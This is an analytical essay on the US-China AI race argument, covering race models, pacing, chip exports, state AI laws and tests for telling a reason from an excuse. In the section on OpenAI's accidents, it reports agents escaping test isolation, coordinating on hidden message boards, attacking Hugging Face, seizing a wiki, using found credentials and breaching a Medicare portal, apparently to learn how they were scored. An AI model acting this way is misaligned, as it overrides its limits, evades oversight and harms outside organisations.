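Less enmity lowers the chance of disaster or leaves it at zero, as does a wider range of capability, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less. It is always safest when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own. Openness between rivals is safer than secrecy in one row but more dangerous in two others, so which is safer depends on the numbers. More competitors usually make disaster more likely. With five teams instead of two, the chances in the second row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

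The model leaves out anyone who thinks a rival's victory would be worse than disaster, because enmity stops at 1. It also leaves out luck, since the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck by giving the better performer a chance of winning equal to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

Here m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory by more.

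Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. Openness lets rivals relax if they learn that they are far apart, but gives them a reason to cut corners if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the second effect in the space race, when the launch of Sputnik showed Americans that they were close behind and led Eisenhower to hurry a delayed satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since South Africa's neighbours might not have been able to race even if they had known about the bombs.

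A careless rival can also make a careful country less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy chooses less safety when its rival is an autocracy that is less concerned about disasters than when its rival is another democracy. If American officials wrongly believe that China is reckless, they may take risks they would otherwise reject.

### Why a leader and a laggard choose differently

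The model by Roussel and colleagues is more useful for comparing America and China, because it allows one country to start ahead. Its four main inputs are the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the cost of a catastrophe, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which is safe, or races. A state that races improves its performance by 0.15 but creates a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

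Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and uncertainty is low, at 0.1 on their scale. Their formulas then give these results, rounded to the nearest point:

| Who races | Leader wins safely | Laggard wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Only the leader | 83% | 3% | 15% |
| Only the laggard | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| Both | 75% | 10% | 15% |

The leader has no reason to race if the laggard is pausing. It would win more often, but some of its wins would end in catastrophe, so its chance of winning safely would fall from 88% to 83%. The laggard would raise its chance of winning safely from 12% to 32% by racing while the leader pauses. It has more reason to risk catastrophe because it is unlikely to win safely if it pauses too.

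Whether it should gamble depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. The next table measures a catastrophe against a rival's safe victory, when the winner gains everything and the loser nothing:

| A catastrophe is | If the rivals are level | If one is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as bad as losing | Both race | Both race |
| 3 times as bad | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 6 times as bad | Trust game | Both pause |
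| 12 times as bad | Both pause | Both pause |

The four outcomes in the model are a joint race, a joint pause, a trust game in which either could happen, and a lone pause by the leader. Roussel and colleagues call the last one "Subversion".

The boundaries depend heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys in which the median estimate of extinction risk was often around 5% and many researchers saw at least a 10% chance of some catastrophe. It is a reasonable guess, but the same figure also determines how much speed a country gains by racing. At 5%, level rivals would both race when a catastrophe is three times as bad as losing. At 30%, they would still be in a trust game when it is twelve times as bad, because a country that paused alone would fall so far behind.

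Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a joint pause more likely. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, American polls and the first international summits on AI safety. Hegseth's January 2026 memo on speed is evidence against such a shift. Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

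### If the leader holds back and the laggard races

The case for racing is strongest in the row where only the laggard races. Because the leader has paused, its rival's chance of winning safely has risen from 12% to 32%, and the rival's project still carries a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the leader now races too, the rival's chance of winning safely falls by 22 percentage points to 10%, while the chance of catastrophe rises by nine points to 15%. Racing is therefore worthwhile if a rival's victory would be more than about two-fifths as bad as a catastrophe, which many people in Washington believe.

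The case for racing is stronger if the laggard fears catastrophe less than the leader does, as Graylin and colleagues' findings about Chinese laboratories suggest it does. Chinese laboratories might then see an American pause as an opportunity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic, but racing can be the better choice without it. In the invented trust game above, a 40% chance that the rival will race is enough.

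This argument works only if the leader's advantage is small. With a gap of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the leader would win safely 92% of the time even if it paused while the laggard raced. If the leader raced too, that would fall to 83%, because the added danger would far outweigh the benefit of speed. If a country could gain three months by dropping its precautions, a gap of 0.2 would be four months and a gap of 0.4 would be eight. The further ahead America is, the less it needs to race when China does.

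However, a wide gap might make the laggard desperate. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap makes a race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. A country that builds a large lead while telling its rival it means to dominate may therefore lose some of the safety the lead could have brought.

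Anyone making this argument also has to show that the rival is racing, or would probably race even if America did not. Chan's evidence about the Chinese government doesn't yet support that.

### Adjusting speed and hiding progress

Roussel and colleagues allow a state only to pause or to race, which leaves out the policy that Amodei proposed. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled that policy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published less than two weeks after his essay. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate below their top speed. The risk of disaster begins when the most capable AI system gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. Pacing means advancing AI no faster than safety knowledge improves.

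The outcome depends on the level of risk. In the simplest version, the risk is constant once AI has outrun safety, and there are two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, lasting restraint is impossible because racing is too profitable. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between the cutoffs, each company should do whatever it expects the other to do, as in a trust game.

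With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research reaches 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint profitable at much lower levels of risk, because a company that paces gives up less speed.

The threat of a future race can also support restraint. Both companies can hold back on the understanding that if either breaks away, they will race from then on. This gives a government a reason to keep the chips and talent it would need to speed up again, but not to use them now, because once a race has started, the threat of one no longer deters anyone.

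Hidden progress weakens that threat. If companies keep new models private for four months before releasing them, and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, a company that secretly races can build a two-month lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of risk, pacing can break down if the delay is long enough. Pacing survives any delay when the risk is very high, but when the risk is low it fails even with immediate disclosure. They suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the delay.

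This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge about rivals can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once. Learning that a rival is close can prompt those teams to cut corners on safety but can't help them enforce restraint. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to cheating, so openness is more useful for maintaining a slow pace than in a final sprint, when nobody has time to respond.

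Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to America and China, but in their model, companies that fall behind lose only profits. In some of the model's equilibria, the leader waits for the follower to catch up before they continue together. A government that fears domination would find waiting much harder to accept than a company would.

### What survives a change of numbers

In every model that includes these factors, rivals are less careful when they are more hostile or the prize for winning is bigger, and they cut fewer corners when doing so gains them little. In these models, a close contest is also dangerous when it is decisive and both sides know how close it is. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the 2013 model, and Roussel and colleagues built on both. All three models also assume that the race ends when someone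 wins, so we can learn little from them about a race in which the loser can recover.

Whether openness helps, whether a bigger lead calms a rival, and how bad a catastrophe must be before a country should pause all depend on numbers that no model can supply. But politicians who use the race argument can be asked whether they would race if they knew China would hold back, and whether they would race if they knew it would not. If they answer yes to both, they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and evidence that China is racing adds nothing to their case. If they would race only if China did, they need that evidence and should be willing to change course if it turns out to be wrong.

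## Working out what a policy does to the lead

A politician who would race only because China is racing still has to show that the proposed policy changes who is ahead. That takes four estimates: how much time or compute the policy costs American companies, what share of the lead that cost represents, how much risk the policy removes, and whether China gains from it. The lead shrinks only by the difference between the two sides' delays:

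lead lost = American delay − Chinese delay.

If a rule delays American models by 30 days, and Chinese companies therefore wait 10 days longer for something to copy, the lead shrinks by 20 days.

A policy's effect on the lead also depends on whether the delay accumulates. If a regulator holds every new model for 30 days, the tenth model is still 30 days late, as long as the company doesn't wait for approval before starting the next one. But a rule that slows research by 10% sets the company back about 36 days in the first year and another 36 in the second.

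To compare a loss of lead with a gain in safety, let D again stand for how bad rival dominance would be and C for how bad a catastrophe would be. A policy is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

months of lead lost × dominance risk per month × (D ÷ C).

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that each month of lead lowers the chance of rival dominance by half a percentage point and that dominance would be half as bad as catastrophe:

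| Lead lost | Share of a three-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead | Catastrophe risk the policy must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 6% | 2% | 0.04 points |
| 30 days | 33% | 13% | 0.25 points |
| 90 days | 100% | 38% | 0.75 points |
| 6 months | 200% | 75% | 1.5 points |

Raschka measured a lead of three months over the best open model, and CAISI's estimate from the spring was eight months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, puts the lead at six to nine months. If a month of lead is worth ten times more than assumed here, the figures in the last column should be multiplied by ten.

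### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and will have 72 hours in New York, where the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

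Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such laws in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten:

1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already tested models for dangerous abilities, on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work itself.
2. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
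3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs in all.
4. He added another 1% for the rules he expected campaigners to seek next, which were outside audits and tracking of chips' locations.

A 2% increase would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years. If the lead scales with the logarithm of the compute advantage, the increase would shorten it by three to six days.

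The 1% figure is the weakest part of this, because it comes from a few informal conversations and expresses delay as a share of cost. A compliance check could hold up a model for two weeks even if it were free. Alexander considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules followed. Training costs would then double, which on his scale is equivalent to about four to seven months, and he agrees that this could change who wins a close race. His forecast of the next demand was good. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

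The benefit is harder to estimate. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Faster reporting would help in such cases, but SB 53 was already in force in June. Its definition of a critical incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the breach may not have qualified. Publishing a safety policy also doesn't stop a company from building a dangerous model. But on the table's assumptions, a rule that shortens the lead by five days is worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe in just one of 2,500 cases.

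China gains little from these laws, since the published policies describe safety tests and not training methods. SB 53 also makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights. If that leads even one company to improve its security, the law could protect more of the lead than it takes away. Alexander adds that small rules now may prevent harsh ones after a disaster, when governments tend to overreact.

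### Blocking state laws

A federal law that blocked state AI laws would remove whatever delay those laws cause, which is probably a few days for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Having to comply with both laws rather than one adds little, because a company that can report an incident to New York within 72 hours should have no trouble meeting California's 15-day deadline.

Defenders of a block have a better case against laws on the use of AI. Under Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, any institution that used AI to make decisions about people had to assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks rules like this could harm the American position more than safety rules do. Rules on use apply to schools, hospitals and small firms, which may give up on AI altogether, and China hopes to win by putting AI to use. Nobody has a good estimate of how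 many months such a law would delay adoption. It might still be a good law, since it protects people from decisions they cannot otherwise contest.

Someone who wants to block state laws because of China should therefore say which ones. Blocking all of them would also remove the safety rules, which reduce the lead very little. Congress could also replace the safety rules rather than just abolish them. A federal bill by the policy writer Dean Ball would override state laws but, as Alexander describes it, cover much the same ground as SB 53. That exchange would barely increase the lead or reduce safety.

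### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get federal approval before they release an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) mentions that the White House was working in August on its own plan to vet frontier models before wide release.

How much of the lead a review uses up depends mainly on how long it takes. A 90-day review could use up a three-month lead in publicly available models. But the company could keep using the model internally to build its successor, so its research need not slow down. If Chinese companies learn from released models, they would have to wait too. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, and a 90-day review would have delayed that switch by 90 days. The review could also overlap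 with precautions companies already take. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release for two months without losing its place at the front.

American users would lose more. Hospitals, software firms and the armed forces would get each model later, and a slow or politicised regulator could hold up a useful model indefinitely. Leavy (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan would give someone the power to recall a faulty model, but no one can recall an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded. Leavy argues that China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and that strict rules would lead developing countries to adopt Chinese models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer's automated system can download the same model many times. But an approval law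 that made open release impossible in America would give China a real advantage in use. Congress could avoid much of that by applying the law only to the most capable models.

Requiring approval before release also fails to address the large risk from models used inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before a regulator that approves releases would have been involved. Rules for internal use would have addressed that risk more directly, but they would also be more likely to slow research.

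### Selling chips to China

Chip sales affect the lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let China buy advanced chips, the ratio could fall to about two. By Alexander's conversion, a fall from ten to two would shorten the lead by about eight to 17 months, some 80 times as much as his safety rules would.

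That projection assumes that China buys the chips America offers, and it largely hasn't. Trump agreed to H200 sales after meeting Xi in 2025, and Washington eased its licensing in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, with roughly as much computing power as Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia. But Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 more H200s, equal to about seven such sites, were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping and had no plans to resume.

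Supporters of sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch, Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its next chip, and Washington could still cut off supplies in a crisis. The revenue also pays for American research. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

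Opponents reply that China would use American chips to train models now and develop its own chips anyway. Alexander observes that China has often bought a foreign technology and then made its own version. He also has a good answer to the claim that chip controls help China by forcing its engineers to become more efficient. If scarcity had that effect, strict safety rules would also help American engineers, and people who make the claim do not usually accept that conclusion. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, warns that they could catch up by 2028 if Washington does not close the loopholes in its chip controls.

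Beijing's behaviour is evidence for both sides. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. That suggests Chinese officials agree with supporters of sales that imports would hold back China's own industry. But it also means that America can't create much dependence, because Beijing will limit purchases before they threaten Huawei. The chips that do get through go to companies such as China's largest internet firms, which can use them to train models at once. Several of these firms had each obtained about 10,000. So America gives up some of its current lead in compute and gets less dependence in return than supporters expect.

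The choice also depends on when the lead matters most. If AI could become decisive within two or three years, selling chips now is a bad trade, because Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia by then. If the contest lasts for decades, slowing Huawei down by selling chips might be worth a smaller lead today.

Chinese companies can get around a ban on chip sales by renting the chips instead. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule meant to stop them from using restricted chips in third countries (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand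 also need one. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, though Nvidia says other customers will make up the difference. While chips are scarce, American companies may be able to buy those that Chinese companies can't rent, so the rule could increase the lead in compute both by limiting China's supply and by adding to America's.

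### Whether America can afford to pace

Parrack, of Forethought, thinks America's lead in compute is large enough to allow pacing. He would limit the compute that companies spend on research but not the compute they use to serve customers. He estimates that a leading American developer gets 1.9 times the research speed from 3.5 times the compute, which implies that speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. Halving the compute would therefore leave about 70% of the speed.

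The American developer could then choose among these speeds:

| Share of its research compute used | Compared with Chinese developer's compute | Compared with Chinese developer's speed | Compared with its own full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 100% |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 75% |
| 29% | equal | equal | 53% |
| 23% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times | 48% |

The American company could match the Chinese developer with 29% of its research compute and spend the other 71% on safety, security or customers. Two equally skilled companies with equal compute should work at the same speed, so the 29% doesn't depend on how progress scales with compute. If progress grows with the square root of compute, the American company would give up a little under half of its progress by making this change.

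The last row approximates a proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that companies cap research on more capable models at 15% of their compute. In their example, a company currently uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would leave it with 23% of its present research compute. They estimate very roughly that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they doubt a year would be enough to make one safe.

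A year is longer than any current estimate of the lead in models, so whether America could adopt the cap and keep its lead depends on how much China would slow down too. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if America slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those companies get from America through distillation, smuggling and spying. Parrack's figures suggest that the American contribution is large. If Chinese research runs at about half the American speed, yet Chinese models stay a roughly constant distance behind, Chinese companies must be making up the difference, most likely by copying.

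*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that pacing in America alone would also slow China, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* makes a similar argument but admits that the evidence is thin, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release comes from American models. It also suggests that companies could slow their releases more than their internal work. That would protect the lead but do little about agents that escape during internal tests.

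In the earlier copying example, the leader improved by ten points a month and stayed 40 points, or four months, ahead. If the leader slows to six points a month, the gap shrinks to about 11 points after a year, or two months at the new pace. The follower also slows, from ten points a month to about seven. If better security also halves the copying, the gap after a year is about 22 points, or three and a half months.

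So Parrack is right that America can pace its research without losing its lead, but matching the Chinese developer's research speed isn't enough if that developer is also copying. America would have to stop most of the leaks or keep its research somewhat faster than the Chinese developer's. Parrack wants companies to use the time that pacing gives them to secure their models. On the assumptions in the first table, losing two months of lead is worthwhile if pacing lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point.

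One of Parrack's three objections to his own argument is that China might pool its companies' compute in a single project while American companies stay separate. If the leading Chinese developer holds half of China's compute, pooling would double what it has and cut the American developer's advantage from 3.5 times to 1.75. The American developer's research would then be only about a third faster. If the Chinese developer started with less than 29% of the national total, a pooled project would have more compute than the American company even before any pacing. Beijing would have to take chips away from the factories and services it wants to supply with AI, and satellites might not reveal the change. America could respond by pooling too, though antitrust law might make that difficult.

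Even then, America would have far more AI to put to use. Parrack calculates that if China spent half its compute on research and one American company matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China would. If four American companies each matched it, America would have 14 times as much left.

The second danger is that export controls fail. If sales and smuggling cut the national advantage in compute from nine times to two, and the leading companies' advantage fell in proportion, the American developer would have only 0.8 times as much compute as its rival. It would then be slower even at full speed, and would have no room to pace. A fall that large would take time, because the projected twofold advantage covers only the chips each country adds in one year, not its total stock. The risk is still a strong reason not to combine pacing with large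 chip sales. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will depend partly on smuggled chips through 2027 and 2028, so enforcement would matter most in the same period as pacing.

America could also lose the lead by accident, since it can't observe a Chinese laboratory's private progress. An American company that found itself two months behind could return to full speed and, at 1.9 times the Chinese rate, catch up in a little over two months. This assumes the better Chinese model isn't speeding up Chinese research. If recursive self-improvement were well under way, the American company might never catch up. It would be safer to slow down while America is clearly ahead, check Chinese models often, and keep enough spare compute to speed up again.

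### What OpenAI's accidents cost

Parrack also suggests that pacing might cause no delay, because haste leads to setbacks. He says failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. That summer, OpenAI's agents also took over a German software wiki to use as another message board, and pulled data from the US Census Bureau with access keys they had found online. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity.

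In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for a new Astra model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

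The July attack is better evidence for Parrack than the shelved model. Keeping agents inside a test environment is a basic precaution, and checking the barriers more thoroughly would probably have taken less time than dealing with the consequences. OpenAI shelved Astra, by contrast, because its tests found a fault. New technologies often fail in development even when nobody is rushing, so a slower company might have trained the same faulty model and lost the same weeks, though we can't test whether it would have.

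Haste can also save time overall despite the setbacks. If skipping a set of checks saves two weeks per model but makes a ten-week pause more likely, the company loses time on average only when the chance of a pause rises by more than 20 percentage points. Testing whether it does would require comparing how many weeks careful and hasty companies lose per model, and why, but the companies have not published the necessary records. Siegler described an apparent lull at the frontier in August without any formal agreement to slow down, but a few quiet weeks could have many causes.

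OpenAI's delays also didn't necessarily shrink America's lead. Anthropic's models set the record that Raschka used to measure that lead, and Anthropic kept releasing models while OpenAI dealt with its problems. When several companies are near the front, a delay of weeks at one of them can leave the country's lead unchanged. No measure of the lead includes the harm to Hugging Face and the Australian government, so a government deciding whether to hurry has to count it separately.

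## Telling a reason from an excuse

The race argument is an excuse when a speaker would use it whatever the facts about China were, to end a discussion, escape a duty or win a benefit. But a politician who mentions China without estimating how a policy would affect the lead may just not have worked that out. Listeners can't observe motives, but they can check whether a speaker's requests fit the stated fear.

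An argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain from its conclusion. A company that sells smoke alarms may be right that a building is a fire risk. The speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Outsiders can estimate how many chips China has, so it makes little difference who reports the figure. Few of them can check a company's claim that a rule would cripple its research, so they have good reason to ask for evidence.

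### How the argument spread

In November 2017, a few months after Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI, Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a New Yorker account of Sam Altman warning American intelligence officials that same year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and saying that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. In that account, one official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

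Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook used the argument against regulation in April 2018, when he told the Senate that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovations such as facial recognition. A photographer captured his notes, which included an answer to any proposal to split up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." He may have believed this even though he prepared it in advance. But Facebook shut down its facial recognition system in November 2021, citing public concern and unclear rules, so it evidently didn't think much depended on that particular technology.

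The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter rules for large technology companies, describes how lobbyists cited China to oppose competition and privacy bills. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former senior defence officials made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. In 2022 an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hold America back in its AI race with China.

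Some of these warnings rested on a poor account of China. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said in 2019 that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up". Beijing did not break them up, but it fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market power. It also passed a data protection law that year, although lobbyists had said Chinese companies could use personal data as they liked. President Biden rejected the antitrust version of the argument in his July 2021 order on competition, which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

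Fear of China did not always help the companies. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, but it also warned that the dominance of a few technology firms threatened American competitiveness. In 2022 Biden's officials restricted chip exports to China, which cost Nvidia sales.

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, became one of Trump's main technology officials, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser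 on AI. These connections help explain how the argument spread, but people who sincerely share a belief also hire and advise each other. Wang also seems to have considered the dangers of a race, since six weeks after the advertisement he and his co-authors published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which opposed an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds work on catastrophic risks and, as Transformer discloses, has close links with Anthropic. Transformer's history of the argument includes few direct replies from the companies it criticises.

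### Four tests

A listener can start by asking whether the speaker names a policy and says how it would affect the lead. Opponents of California's SB 1047 named one in 2024. The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, and Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said it would "let China take the lead on AI". For that to happen, the tests would have had to delay American companies by more than their entire lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

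The campaign against state laws has since grown, and its argument has become vaguer. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China "surge ahead". That is a fair worry about laws that discourage schools and hospitals from using AI, but Scott Alexander's estimates suggest that a disclosure law like SB 53 would set American AI back by only days. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a fund for influencing elections that raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its donors could apply that description to almost any rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

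It also helps to ask whether the speaker supports measures that would protect the lead but hurt their own interests, such as tighter security at AI companies or limits on chip sales. In November 2025 Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, and complained about new state regulations. His company, Nvidia, was trying to sell China more chips at the time. It has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

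Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, calls the race argument "a self-serving con" and says that officials who truly feared China would not be "arming" it with Nvidia's chips. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI safety rules. His accusation goes too far, because someone can fear China and still favour selling it the chips. Some supporters of the sales, such as Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, think they give China less reason to make its own chips. But Nvidia would profit from the sales, so its support for them is no evidence that it fears China. Its willingness to give up some other business for the sake of the lead would be better evidence.

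The third test is whether a change in the lead would alter the conclusion. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said it showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety. In September 2026 Trump said that America was ahead and should keep going to stay there. The administration used both a close race and a comfortable lead as reasons for fewer rules. These positions can be consistent, since someone who thinks the race never ends will always want to be ahead. But a bigger lead should make each extra month of lead matter less, so it is reasonable to ask how large a lead would be enough to allow a particular safety rule.

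People have also drawn the same conclusion from opposite descriptions of China. Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions because Chinese companies faced lighter ones. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, told a Senate hearing that America should beware of "adopting regulations that China has put in place", according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Neither man contradicted himself, but if strict and loose Chinese rules are both reasons for America to regulate less, the conclusion hardly depends on what China's rules are.

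The Trump administration has sometimes accepted delay. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). That month Trump also signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). These decisions suggest that his officials take some dangers seriously. Having accepted these delays, the administration can't consistently reject another safety rule just because it would cause a two-week delay.

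Finally, a listener should ask who gains from the exemption. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The company warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost the legal right to train on copyrighted work.

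OpenAI had a point, because a Chinese company might train on the same books without paying and end up with a better model. But the lead depends on access to the books, and the government could preserve that access while requiring companies to pay a set fee, much as radio stations pay songwriters. If the fees added 10% to the cost of training, they would shorten the lead by about two to four weeks, on Alexander's assumption that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. The government could also pay the fees itself if it thought those weeks vital. Someone who mainly wants to protect the lead should be willing to consider either arrangement. A company that insists on using the books for free is also asking writers and publishers to subsidise it.

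### Anthropic's interest in slowing down

Critics of Amodei's pacing proposal have accused him of the same kind of self-interest. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from newer competitors. He added that AI companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But liability is a good reason to slow down, because the law makes companies pay for harm partly to make them more careful.

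But Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule can't both protect Anthropic and ruin it, so he and Sacks could both be right only if they were talking about different rules.

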